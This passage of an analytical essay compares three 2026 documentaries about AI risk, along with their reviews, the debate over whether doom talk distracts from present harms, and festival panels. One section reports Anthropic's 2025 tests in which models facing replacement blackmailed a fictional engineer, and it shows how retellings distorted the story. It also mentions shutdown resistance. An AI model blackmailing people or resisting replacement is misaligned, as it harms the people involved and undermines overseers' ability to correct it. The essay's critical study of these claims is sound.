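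The fourth part covers harms that AI is already causing. The journalist Karen Hao and the linguist Emily Bender describe the water and electricity that data centres use, and other scenes deal with deepfakes, inequality and lost jobs. The film also includes parents whose children killed themselves after exchanges with an AI. Bender disagrees with the film's whole arrangement. She argues that current talk about AI can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting". Roher gives her time to say so, but after two long parts about whether AI will destroy the world or save it.

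The last part of the film explains the race and brings in the chief executives. Harris describes two ways to fail. If every company releases whatever it likes, somebody will misuse it. If everyone stops, people lose the benefits, and stopping would work only if China stopped too. He wants a path between them. Roher then stages a false ending with hopeful pictures of babies. The real ending asks viewers to contact their representatives and support international agreement. TechRepublic also lists corporate transparency, legal liability and regulation that adapts as AI changes.

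The film moves quickly through Harris's argument against a full stop. Mowshowitz was disappointed that nobody explained how China might be persuaded, though he accepted that this was beyond the film's scope. How to persuade China is probably the film's most important question for a viewer, because whether the proposed remedy is realistic depends on the answer.

### A father who asks the questions

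The directors made Roher the film's stand-in for the audience. His wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, was expecting their first child while Tyrell's partner was also pregnant, and the babies were born a week apart. Kwan says this coincidence gave the team its first "aha" moment, because a parent's question about the future would make a cold subject personal. In Slovic's terms, Roher's son is the one identified person in a story about billions. He gives the film an individual to focus on, which is otherwise difficult because nobody has lived through an extinction.

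Roher told the Associated Press that he was "a proxy for everyone". When an expert starts talking about superintelligence, Roher interrupts to say that he isn't following and that it sounds like science fiction. Wang says Roher's great skill is knowing when to make people explain themselves. Tremper tested the film on his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, and says his father understood it.

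Roher asks all his interviewees whether they would have a child now. The question is clever because an ordinary person understands what it means when an expert would not start a family, but finds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe hard to interpret. Yudkowsky says he won't have children as things stand. The optimists say there has never been a better time. Dario Amodei says people should do whatever they would have done anyway.

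The answers about having children are weak evidence about AI, though, because two experts could agree exactly about the danger and still give Roher opposite answers. Mowshowitz thinks that AI may well kill everyone, but also that people should have children, because a child's life is worth living even if humanity does not survive. Roher himself began to judge people by whether they had children. He told Toronto Life that he liked Hassabis better than Amodei and suggested that this might be because Amodei has no children, then admitted that he was being unfair.

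"No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March," Altman tells Roher, and Silverstein describes the sound in the theatre at the premiere as half laugh and half gasp. Altman became a parent in 2025, so the conversation was already about a year old. The answer is charming but not much use, because it conveys only how Altman feels. He is more revealing elsewhere, when he says that children born today will never be smarter than AI, which unsettles him "a little bit". When Roher raises the idea of a promise that all will go well, Altman replies, "That is impossible."

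The drawings and puppets have a similar purpose to the baby. In POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, Tyrell said they wanted a visibly handmade film, with fingerprints on the puppets and small mistakes, as an antidote to AI. Much of the animation comes from the notebook Roher is always drawing in. When he has a panic attack while talking to his parents, his drawings flash past. The film also has an "anxiety mountain".

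In *The Social Dilemma*, Orlowski misled viewers about what the algorithm was by portraying it as three people. The animation in Roher and Tyrell's *The AI Doc* mostly depicts Roher's state of mind, so it can't mislead viewers about software. The drawback is that much of what viewers learn is about his anxiety. Tallerico liked *The AI Doc* but found it overdirected in places.

The jokes make a frightening film bearable and its claims easy to repeat. One interviewee says there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on building an AI that could end the world. That was a fair criticism of American federal law, but the European Union's AI Act already placed duties on developers of the most capable models.

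### The AI that blackmailed an engineer

Nearly every account of the film includes its story about an AI attempting blackmail. The story comes from a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, in the technical document released with its model Claude Opus 4. Testers told the model that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a newer AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They deliberately left it little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. Even when the emails described the new AI as more capable and sharing its values, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. When it had more options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to people in charge.

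In June 2025 Anthropic published a broader study of 16 models from several developers. This is the version with the five o'clock deadline, and the victim is an executive at another invented company. Most of the leading models blackmailed him at high rates when they faced replacement or when the company's plans conflicted with the goal the testers had set. They almost never did so when neither was the case. Anthropic said it knew of no such case outside a test.

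Chatfield quotes an interviewee in the film as saying that Anthropic "made a simulated environment" in which the AI read the company's emails, learned that it would be replaced and that the lead engineer was having an affair, "and on its own, it used that information to blackmail the engineer". A longer captioned clip on Tubescript matches this quotation and includes the next few lines. The speaker acts out the AI refusing to go, and someone asks whether it did that without being taught and is told that it learned to on its own.

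Most of this is accurate. The speaker mentions the simulation first, and nobody told the model to blackmail anyone. But "on its own" leaves out how much the testers had arranged. Without hearing the percentages or which options the model lacked, viewers cannot tell a model that will blackmail people whenever it is useful from one that often does so when it has few alternatives. The model had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many examples of blackmail and of computers that refuse to be switched off. Some of these, such as HAL, may have influenced its behavior.

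Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World* later gave a careful version of the story. Either Harris or his colleague Aza Raskin told another version on The Oprah Podcast, in *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, an episode whose audience had just watched the film.

| Version | Who is blackmailed | Still a test? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | An invented engineer (May) or executive (June) | Yes | |
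| The film | The lead engineer | Yes | The testers no longer limit the AI's options |
| Splice Today | An adulterous engineer | Yes | The replacement becomes a shutdown |
| The Oprah Podcast | The lead engineer | Yes | The AI thinks that it doesn't want to be "exterminated" |
| SHOOTonline | "Its programmers" | No | One victim becomes several, and the affair disappears |
| Silverstein | A CEO | No | The engineer is promoted, and the AI "feared" replacement |
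| Tallerico | Nobody in particular | No | The AI acts "to keep itself alive" |

The three shortest versions don't mention that the blackmail happened in a simulation, so a reader would think an AI had blackmailed a real person. Two of them also give the AI a motive, either fear or the wish to live, that neither Anthropic's tests nor the loss-of-control argument depends on. The writers weren't trying to deceive anyone, but each had only half a sentence for the story and kept the dramatic parts.

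Harris's remark about high school also changed in the retelling. He was reporting what some acquaintances expect, but Nonfics wrote that an interviewee in *The AI Doc* "bluntly predicts" that children born today will not reach high school. Chatfield attributes the expectation to "brilliant researchers" who admit it casually, and prints the sentence three times.

### What critics objected to

The harshest review came out of Sundance, where TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) called the film an unproductive both-sides documentary, mainly because the heads of AI companies speak unchallenged although they stand to make a fortune. In The Verge, Pulliam-Moore's *The AI Doc or How I Became an Apocaloptimist review* (2026) blamed the film's weaknesses on "too much access and not enough thought". *Wired*'s reviewer also thought Roher went too easy on the executives, although Briefly's summary of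 that review, *A New AI Documentary Puts CEOs in the Hot Seat*, includes the film's bluntest exchange, in which Altman answers "You shouldn't" when asked why anyone should trust him to guide AI.

Mowshowitz agrees that Roher did not grill the executives but thinks he was right not to. Roher lacked the technical knowledge to ask the questions an expert would ask, so it was better to be friendly and keep them talking. The exchange about trust supports this, since an embarrassed or hostile Altman might not have said what he did.

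But some follow-up questions need no expertise. Altman tells Roher that OpenAI makes AI safe by releasing models step by step and testing them, and that it can use its lead over competitors to be careful. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic even then. Given the film's account of the race, Roher could have asked what happens to safety if the lead disappears. He seems to have noticed the problem. He told Toronto Life that he found Altman's views on how companies are releasing AI "insufficient" and that Altman was the scariest of the executives. The film would have been more useful if it had included that reaction.

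The second complaint is false balance. TheWrap objects that the film opens in despair, moves on to hope and ends with the lesson that both sides have problems and everyone should do their best. The order matters because each group speaks at length before anyone answers it. ScreenAnarchy admits the approach can look noncommittal but defends it as reflecting the subject's uncertainty.

Mowshowitz defends Roher's decision to let the optimists talk because it allowed the audience to see that they had no answer to Ladish or Yudkowsky. In his view, they offer good moods rather than arguments, and expect technology to improve life because it has done so before. The writer Aella left the film angry with the optimists because they had no answer.

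This works only if Roher found the best people on that side. Mowshowitz himself cites the economist Robin Hanson, who says there are better arguments for low risk that nobody in the film made. One is Thorstad's objection that an agent that would benefit from power won't necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. Diamandis's example of a lungfish moving onto land is a poor substitute. So the film may treat the people in it fairly without giving their position a fair hearing.

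Mowshowitz lists people from both camps among those who recommended the film, including Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the pseudonymous accelerationist "Beff Jezos", who appears in it. The institute nevertheless published answers to viewers' questions, saying that it thinks continued AI development will kill everyone and that it wants a treaty to stop that development.

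Few people were satisfied with the part on present harms. Tallerico wanted more about people who use AI to make fake nude pictures and about chatbots that tell people how to kill themselves. He also thought Roher let the optimists promise every child a tutor and every home a doctor without asking who could afford them. Mowshowitz considered some of the environmental and social complaints "essentially fake" and was glad the film didn't dwell on them. TheWrap pointed out that the film premiered in front of filmmakers but barely covers the threat to their work. The omission is strange because both directors worry about that threat. Roher told POV Magazine that he expects fewer writers, cinematographers and directors to find work.

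TheWrap finds the film self-absorbed, complaining that it cuts back to Roher's face so often that a subject affecting everyone seems to be about one man's anxiety. Nonfics defends the cuts because they give viewers somebody to identify with, and says he seems to be asking on the audience's behalf. Roher's remarks at the premiere support both views. He called it the most personal thing he had ever made and said, "This is a film about AI, but it's really a film about my family." Focusing on him is a sound way to explain AI, and beginners seem to have found him good company. It is less helpful as a guide to what to do about AI, because the film resolves his anxiety. Lindy tells him that the world is always ending but always beginning too, which comforts a new father but doesn't help decide whether a company should release a model.

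TheWrap said the film was already dated because its makers had finished it before Musk's chatbot Grok started producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Harris concedes on screen that any example will look clumsy by the time the film comes out. Kwan says the team expected this and built the film around the economic, political and ideological pressures on companies rather than what AI could do at the time. That was sensible, because the film's account of the AI race has aged much better than its examples.

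### Audiences

Focus Features opened the film in 786 cinemas. According to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026), it took $646,020 in its first weekend, or $822 per cinema. At about $12 a ticket, that is fewer than 70 people per cinema over three days. Takings fell 61 percent the next weekend. After two weeks the film had taken $1,271,825 in America, or roughly 100,000 tickets, and five days later people could rent or buy it at home.

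This is poor for a wide release, and it hardly looks like the "movement that's the size of humanity" that Harris told the Associated Press he hoped for. The film then went to the streaming service Peacock, according to Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, which also includes a discussion guide for people who have just seen it. By mid-September it was on Netflix and other services. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) says that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it, a figure that counts subscribers rather than viewers. Harris's model was *The Social Dilemma*, also on Netflix, which Shapira says reached 100 million people.

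The makers also wanted people to watch the film together. They showed it to high-school students in Salt Lake City, and Kwan says one heavy ChatGPT user told them it made him question how he was using the program. The Center for Humane Technology asks supporters to host screenings, and colleges have done so, including one screening with a panel discussion described in Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026).

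Viewers seem to take different messages from the film. In Oprah Winfrey's podcast audience, a woman who works on AI at Salesforce said the film would make her think twice when she went back to work, while a man said he felt less scared. Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* is by a viewer who normally chooses Jane Austen adaptations over technology documentaries. She stopped on this one when she saw the words "What is AI?" and then watched experts struggle to answer. Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* credits the film with "allaying the most extreme fears", an effect Yudkowsky presumably did not intend when he agreed to take part. These few people chose to see the film or had it shown to them, so their reactions are weak evidence about audiences in general, but such a mix is roughly what one would expect from a film that spends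 half an hour on each mood.

### Roher in October

Shortly before the release, Roher told the Associated Press that if people could walk the narrow path between the dangers, "I think it will be OK." On 8 October 2026, after a number of AI-driven hacks and other incidents earlier in the year, he and Harris appeared on Democracy Now! "I'm really scared," Roher said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), adding that he was struggling to keep what he knew about AI separate from the rest of his life. This was a change of degree, since he had told Winfrey in the spring that AI was "really scary". But by October he could explain his fear by pointing to real incidents instead of Anthropic's invented engineer.

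Harris still talked about the race. He said it would change once companies and countries feared everybody losing more than they feared losing to each other.

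## Documentaries that frame the danger differently, 2026

Emily Bender, the linguist who objects to talk of doom in Roher and Tyrell's *The AI Doc*, also appears in Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*. It premiered at the same Sundance festival on 26 January 2026, a day before *The AI Doc*. Veatch argues that the idea of artificial intelligence descends from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and that companies use the promise of superintelligence to sell a harmful product. A third documentary, which Nick Holt brought to the Tribeca festival in New York in June, is mainly about Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that people will lose control of the kind of machine Veatch considers a fantasy.

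### How Veatch made *Ghost in the Machine*

The film began when a friend signed Veatch up for a group of artists trying out Sora, OpenAI's video generator, before its release. She told anlen and Cizek, in *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*, that the racial stereotypes were obvious at once. When she asked for women standing in a coffee shop, the women wore less with each new attempt. She assumed OpenAI didn't know and started collecting research for the company. Its artist liaison gave her a document to put the research in, and she eventually concluded that nobody there cared.

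Veatch paid for the film herself, apart from a small grant for archive footage. She says films critical of technology are hard to fund now that the distributors are technology companies, and that meeting the technical standards of Netflix or HBO costs at least $1 million. Netflix did distribute *The Social Dilemma*, so such companies will distribute some critical films, but its director, Orlowski, was not asking viewers to reject social media altogether.

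With so little money, she interviewed nearly forty people over Zoom, including Bender, the science writer Angela Saini, the historian Becca Lewis and the philosopher Jonathan Flowers. According to Hyperallergic's *How to Survive AI* (2026), she deliberately left out chief executives and anyone else with a direct interest in the AI industry. She cut the interviews together with old television, news clips and AI-generated images. She added a label in the corner of the screen, "AI" or "NOT AI", after finding that her friends and family couldn't tell the difference.

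TheWrap's *'Ghost in the Machine' Review* (2026) calls the film more of a video essay than a conventional documentary. Veatch never appears in it, although her experience with Sora would have made her as good a stand-in for the audience as Roher. Nobody on screen interrupts an expert to admit being lost. Hyperallergic suggests watching the film at home, where viewers can pause it.

### From Galton to the chatbot

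The film has eight chapters and moves quickly, but its main argument is short:

1. Eugenicists shaped the measurement of intelligence, modern statistics and the early Silicon Valley.
2. AI companies still use that inheritance, both in their methods and in their goal of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.
3. Their products do harm now, to the people they depict, the workers who prepare their data and the communities around data centres.
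4. So superintelligence is a sales pitch based on pseudoscience, and people should resist AI.

The history is mostly sound. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped to breed a race as far above modern Europeans as he thought they were above Africans. Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics, spent years trying to quantify differences between races. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel prize for the transistor, appears in an old interview proposing a "voluntary sterilization bonus plan", which would have paid people to be sterilised.

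Some of the links to eugenics are weaker. Ms. Magazine's *The Masculinist and Eugenicist Origins of AI Are Writ Large* (2026) repeats the claim that IQ tests come out of eugenics. But Alfred Binet devised the first widely used intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and American eugenicists took it over later. In a clip played in KPBS's *'Ghost in the Machine' explores AI's roots in eugenics*, a speaker lists logistic regression, a way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, among the tools that came "specifically out of eugenics". The curve it uses comes from a Belgian mathematician's work on population growth in the 1830s, decades before Galton coined the word "eugenics".

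Engadget's *Sundance doc 'Ghost in the Machine' draws a damning line* speculates that Shockley's thinking could have influenced John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. Shockley's thinking probably didn't influence the term itself, since his campaign about race and intelligence began in the 1960s.

Veatch told KPBS that eugenics reaches present-day AI by two routes, one of which is statistics. She has a good point that turning people into data is never neutral, because somebody decides what to record. But a correlation is the same calculation whoever invented it, and Buolamwini and Gebru needed statistics to show that face software performed poorly on darker-skinned women.

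The other route is through the word "general". In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and inferred a single underlying ability. The AI researchers who popularised "artificial general intelligence" in the 2000s mainly wanted a contrast with narrow programs, such as those that could only play chess. Calling a system general in this sense means that it can do many things, and doesn't require believing in Spearman's single ability.

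The two meanings sometimes mix, though. Veatch mentions a 2023 Microsoft paper, presumably "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which claimed to find early signs of AGI in GPT-4. The first version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement, signed by 52 academics, that also defended claims about racial differences in IQ. The definition covers reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and doesn't mention race.

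The harms Veatch documents would matter whatever Pearson had believed. She opens with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that started praising Hitler within a day of its release in 2016, mainly because Twitter users had fed it racist material. She also covers the Kenyan workers who sort and moderate data for AI companies, often under bad conditions.

The argument fails at its conclusion because it judges a claim by where it came from, which is the *genetic fallacy*. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off, and this reasoning doesn't depend on measuring IQ or ranking human beings. The worry would be the same if one dropped the word "intelligence" and described a program that can break into computers, persuade people and plan ahead.

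The film's evidence about marketing has a similar limit, because a name chosen to win support can still describe sound research. McCarthy says on camera that he invented the term artificial intelligence "when we were trying to get money for a summer study". The mathematician Richard Bellman, by his own account, chose the name "dynamic programming" partly to get past a defence secretary who hated research, and the method has worked well for seventy years.

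Still, where an idea came from can matter. It matters if the only reason to believe in superintelligence is that Sam Altman says it is coming, and Engadget takes the film to be mainly about how anyone can trust such men with the future. It also matters if the case for superintelligence still relies partly on the old idea. A machine smarter than any person is easy to imagine if intelligence is a single scale, as many IQ testers believed. Someone who thinks that abilities come in many unrelated kinds has a reason to doubt that a machine will simply surpass everybody. But that doubt depends on what abilities are like, not on the character of the people who invented the scale.

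### Reviews and the sale to public television

TheWrap and Hyperallergic both called the film a Molotov cocktail as praise. TheWrap thought that if any documentary could burst the AI bubble, it was this one. ScreenAnarchy's *Sundance 2026 Review* (2026) recommended it as a primer but found it "by turns exhaustive and exhausting". The harshest review, InSession Film's *'Ghost in the Machine' is Already Behind the Times* (2026), gave it a D+ for too much exposition, too little cinema and dated examples. The Film Stage's *Ghost in the Machine lays out the evils* (2026) found it effective but "disappointingly mundane".

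In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) answered the complaint about age by saying that history doesn't expire when companies move on to their next marketing strategy. That is a fair defence of the chapters on Pearson and Shockley, but it would not protect a claim about what AI can't do. Bender is not a neutral critic, since she appears in both Sundance films and praises the one that supports her views. But she was right that a speaker in the other, *The AI Doc*, says unchallenged that AI can uncover the patterns of "the entire universe", so the overstatement that Chatfield repeated came from the film.

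Several critics disliked Veatch's use of AI images in a film that tells people to reject AI. In Review Online (2026) found her closing call to resist "especially limp" for this reason. anlen and Cizek raised the same objection with her by quoting Flowers, who asks at the end of the film why anyone needs AI in anything at all. Veatch replied that the images are a punchline, and compared them to feminist video art that used the look of patriarchy to attack it. One of them is a dancing jug of Kool-Aid, a joke about believing whatever the industry says. The joke is clear enough, but it didn't need AI, because somebody could have drawn the jug.

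Veatch's film went to 20 festivals, ten cinemas and more than 60 community screenings in about six months, while anyone could rent it online for $20, according to *Inside the "Ghost in the Machine" Release* (2026), a newsletter from Kinema, the company that handled her screenings. She had not pitched the film to public television, but Noland Walker of ITVS, the non-profit that produces the PBS series *Independent Lens*, contacted her after she appeared on a podcast. PBS broadcast it on 14 September and put it on YouTube for free. The film ran 110 minutes at Sundance, but Random Lengths News' *"Ghost in the Machine" considers AI doomsday hype* (2026) lists it at 97 minutes.

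The broadcaster also softened the message. Veatch told anlen and Cizek that she wants people to come away thinking "Ew, why would I use this technology?" In its listing for *Ghost in the Machine*, PBS asks whether people can still use AI "to create a more equitable future". The host who introduced the broadcast on PBS Wisconsin promised the "pros and dangerous cons of AI", although Engadget had complained that Veatch leaves no room for the pros. He then read a definition of eugenics and cheerfully admitted that an AI had written it.

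### The distraction argument

KPBS's host introduced *Ghost in the Machine* by saying that some experts see talk of an AI doomsday as a distraction from harms AI is doing today. *Nature*'s editors had already made this distraction argument in 2023, in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports that specialists interviewed for the study had the same worry about stories of superintelligence in popular culture.

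The fullest academic treatment is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. As they reconstruct the argument, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer the discussion towards the future.
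- It leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

All of this is supposed to draw attention and resources away from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of these claims. They think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the growing fear. Executives also dominated the debates over tobacco and energy, where they played down the dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be trade-offs, because cleaning biased data might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

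Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which paid for *Slaughterbots*, so the paper comes from one side of the debate. Some of its evidence is also out of date, since it cites Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI as proof that politicians cared about present harms.

Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026), which supports Veatch's film, makes a stronger claim, attributing the autumn's news about rogue AI agents to the oligarchs' "desperate need to keep the AI bubble inflated". Random Lengths News begins its article on the film with a reply from Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who says the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone and "This is not a marketing stunt." Both could be partly right, because a warning that helps sales can still be sincere and true. But the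 hacks that TVW described had victims outside the AI companies, and those victims had no reason to help the companies advertise.

The argument is most convincing about a film's limited running time. One that spends more time on extinction has less for the Kenyan workers, and the characters in *Writing Doom* drop present harms almost as soon as they mention them. But Veatch makes a similar trade-off, since her viewers hear about superintelligence only as something that companies sell.

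### What headlines did to 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether doomsday talk crowds out people's other worries about AI. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, meaning that they wrote down their predictions before collecting the data.

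The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, which read nothing, each participant read five headlines with short opening texts on one of three themes: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

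| Effect of the existential headlines, compared with no headlines | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seems capable of existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI seems capable of immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Immediate harms seem likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
| Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

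Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so their results need correcting for the number of tests. "Uncertain" here means that the effect could easily be chance after that correction. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study fits the distraction argument. It just missed the usual significance threshold after correction (P = 0.051) and did not reappear in the larger third study. In that study, all the groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

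These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a reader who hears about extinction stops caring about bias or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about the versions critics care about most, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Participants also read only a few sentences once, and a person who has heard about doom every week for three years may react differently.

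The studies did not test films either. *The AI Doc* spends far longer on each mood than anyone spends reading five headlines. It also uses music and animation, and features a baby. A film might have a larger effect on viewers' worry about extinction and, because it takes up an evening, on what they talk about afterwards. It might equally make them more worried about AI in general. There was a hint of this in the first study, which found a small rise in concern about immediate harm.

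Hoes described the finding cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, says the distraction claim "simply is not true", but Hoes's wording fits the evidence better.

### Hinton in the woods

Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at Tribeca on 6 June 2026 and runs for about two hours, covers both a present harm and a possible catastrophe. In Variety's *Nick Holt on Tribeca Doc*, Holt describes AI as a developing intelligence. He tells its history like the story of a growing child, which learns to recognise animals and play Atari games, and later to get around human commands. An AI suggested the film's title when Holt asked for a catchy one (New York Theater, 2026), but viewers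 learn this only at the very end.

The film centers on Hinton, 78, whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible and who now wants to warn people about it. Holt films him in natural settings, partly because Hinton's father was a well-known entomologist. Holt also interviews Demis Hassabis and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk and Altman appear only in other people's footage, though Holt tried to arrange an interview with Altman. Much of the drama comes from people changing their minds. Musk, for instance, says that with AI "we are literally summoning the demon", and later founds xAI.

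After a clip of HAL from *2001*, Hinton asks how often anyone has seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. It is an excellent question for a film because viewers supply the argument themselves. It is weaker as evidence because Hinton has elsewhere given an example, a baby whose mother does what it needs, and because in no previous case had the less intelligent side designed the more intelligent one.

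The second hour turns to Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, is the only victim the film identifies. He killed himself in 2024 after months of sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, and they settled in January 2026. Holt blames the company for releasing the product too quickly, and points out that it added safeguards for minors afterwards.

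Holt tells the story in two ways that don't fit together well. Hinton tells him to think of AI as a species, and a new species, like a child, grows by itself. But in Garcia's part of the film, a company chose to release a product without protections that it was able to add later. Depending on which part they remember, viewers may think of AI as a force of nature or as a product with a manufacturer.

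TheWrap's *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review* (2026) found the film enlightening and described it as a "vibrating entity of freeform anxiety" that spends almost no time on AI's benefits. The reviewer did not mean this as criticism, because Holt had set out to give a warning. Movie Archer's *AI* (2026) gave it 8.5 out of 10 but found it bloated around the middle. In Hell Gate's *A New AI Documentary Wonders*, the writer says the film left them knowing too much, and admits asking friends two weeks earlier how an AI could possibly run a radio station. The film evidently works for beginners, at least in frightening them.

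Near the end, Holt asks Hinton, in stronger language, whether everyone is doomed. Hinton says he really doesn't know, and that when he is slightly depressed he thinks "people are toast".

### Three films, four questions

The documentaries differ more clearly on Entman's four functions of framing than in their subject. The entries for Holt's remedy are partly inferred because his film is mainly a warning.

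| | *Ghost in the Machine* | *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | *The AI Doc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI companies exploit workers, spread prejudice and sell a fantasy of superintelligence | People are building something that they may be unable to control, and it has already harmed some of them | AI could bring catastrophe or great benefits, and is already doing harm |
| Cause | Racist ideas about intelligence, and a few men's wish for money and power | Ambition, rivalry and products released too early | A race that no company or country dares to leave |
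| Moral judgement | The industry is rotten, and using its products is a little shameful | Hinton is right to warn people, and those who speed up are reckless | Most of those involved mean well, but nobody should simply trust them |
| Remedy | Refuse AI, organise at work, and demand regulation and labour protections | Listen to the warning, and add safeguards before release | Contact representatives, and press for transparency, liability and international agreement |

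## Festival panels and post-screening discussions, 2024 to 2026

Many people who saw these documentaries in 2026 stayed afterwards to hear a director or a panel of guests take questions, and a few minutes of discussion could change what the film seemed to be about.

Organisers frame a danger mainly by choosing the guests. If a cinema held a discussion after showing the invented film about the hospital AI, a lawyer from the company would talk about testing and liability, a nurse about staffing, and a safety researcher about whether anyone could have switched the AI off. The moderator's questions narrow the subject further. "Is AI moving too fast?" makes speed the issue even for a guest who says no, and "Who approved the sale?" leads the guests to look for someone to blame. Discussions often end with a proposed remedy, such as a petition, a vote or advice to learn the software. Organisers have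 much less control over how the audience behaves.

### The reel that an audience booed

South by Southwest (SXSW), held each March in Austin, Texas, is both a technology conference and a film festival. In 2024, the audience at the premiere of *The Fall Guy*, a romantic comedy about a stuntman, first watched a reel of less than a minute in which conference speakers praised AI. Quartz reported that one speaker said people needed to stop resisting, and another advised them to use AI and not "be run over by it". The audience booed. According to JoBlo, Peter Deng, who led ChatGPT at OpenAI, drew loud jeers for saying that AI "fundamentally makes us more human".

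The reel frames resistance to AI as the problem, people's own reluctance as the cause, and adopting the product as the remedy. Its makers took clips from the previous day's panels and events and cut any questions the speakers had been answering. The journalist Kara Swisher's remark that every company will use AI to become more efficient is a forecast, which an actor could agree with and find depressing. Next to advice to stop resisting, it probably sounded like praise for AI.

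The boos at SXSW are a poor measure of public opinion because they came from a film audience with a direct interest in the matter. Quartz cites *Variety*'s remark that many of them were probably writers and actors who had spent much of 2023 on strike, partly over AI, so their anger is easy to understand. USC Annenberg's *AI has begun with fear* treats the boos as a sign of where public opinion is heading, on the grounds that no audience is more supportive of new technology than the one at SXSW. That argument would be stronger if the conference's investors and executives had booed.

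Festival discussions of AI risk that year were mostly about people losing jobs to new tools. Neither the reel nor the boos concerned machines escaping human control. At the same festival, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, appeared on stage with the editor of the business magazine *Fast Company* to discuss how AI was reshaping film, television and interactive media (SAG-AFTRA, 2024).

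### Two film teams at Sundance

By January 2026 Sundance had two documentaries about much larger dangers, but the first panel on either was about filmmaking. Sundance Film Festival's *Anatomy of a Doc* (2026) lists Daniel Roher, Charlie Tyrell, and the producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper, with Angelique Jackson, an entertainment writer at *Variety*. They spoke on 23 January, four days before *The AI Doc* premiered, so almost nobody in the room could have seen it. Adobe, a software company that sells AI image tools to artists, hosted the panel. The advertised topics were access, research, editing and practical constraints, so the panel was unlikely to spend much time on extinction.

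Three days later, Roher, Tyrell and their fellow producer Daniel Kwan shared a stage with Valerie Veatch, the director of *Ghost in the Machine*. The session was part of the Story Forum, which VIMooZ's *2026 Sundance Film Festival Unveils Beyond Film Talks and Events* (2026) describes as a first-time event, also presented by Adobe. Diana Williams, a producer who used to develop *Star Wars* projects at Lucasfilm, moderated the discussion. She sits on a planning committee of the Science and Entertainment Exchange, the service that finds scientists for screenwriters.

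The films and the directors' interviews show that both teams distrusted the companies, wanted regulation, thought artists had reason to worry, and made the look of their images part of the argument. They disagreed about whether superintelligence is a danger or a sales pitch, and therefore about whom to interview and what to ask of viewers.

Sundance Collab's *Beyond the Hype* says the session covered the history and the "potential futures" of AI in society. This was a tactful way to pair the two films, since Veatch could cover the past and Roher the future. But they can't both be right about the future. If Veatch is right, much of *The AI Doc* is about a fantasy, and if Roher's interviewees are right, Veatch has told her viewers to ignore the most serious danger. To bring out this disagreement, a moderator would have had to ask each of them what evidence would change their mind.

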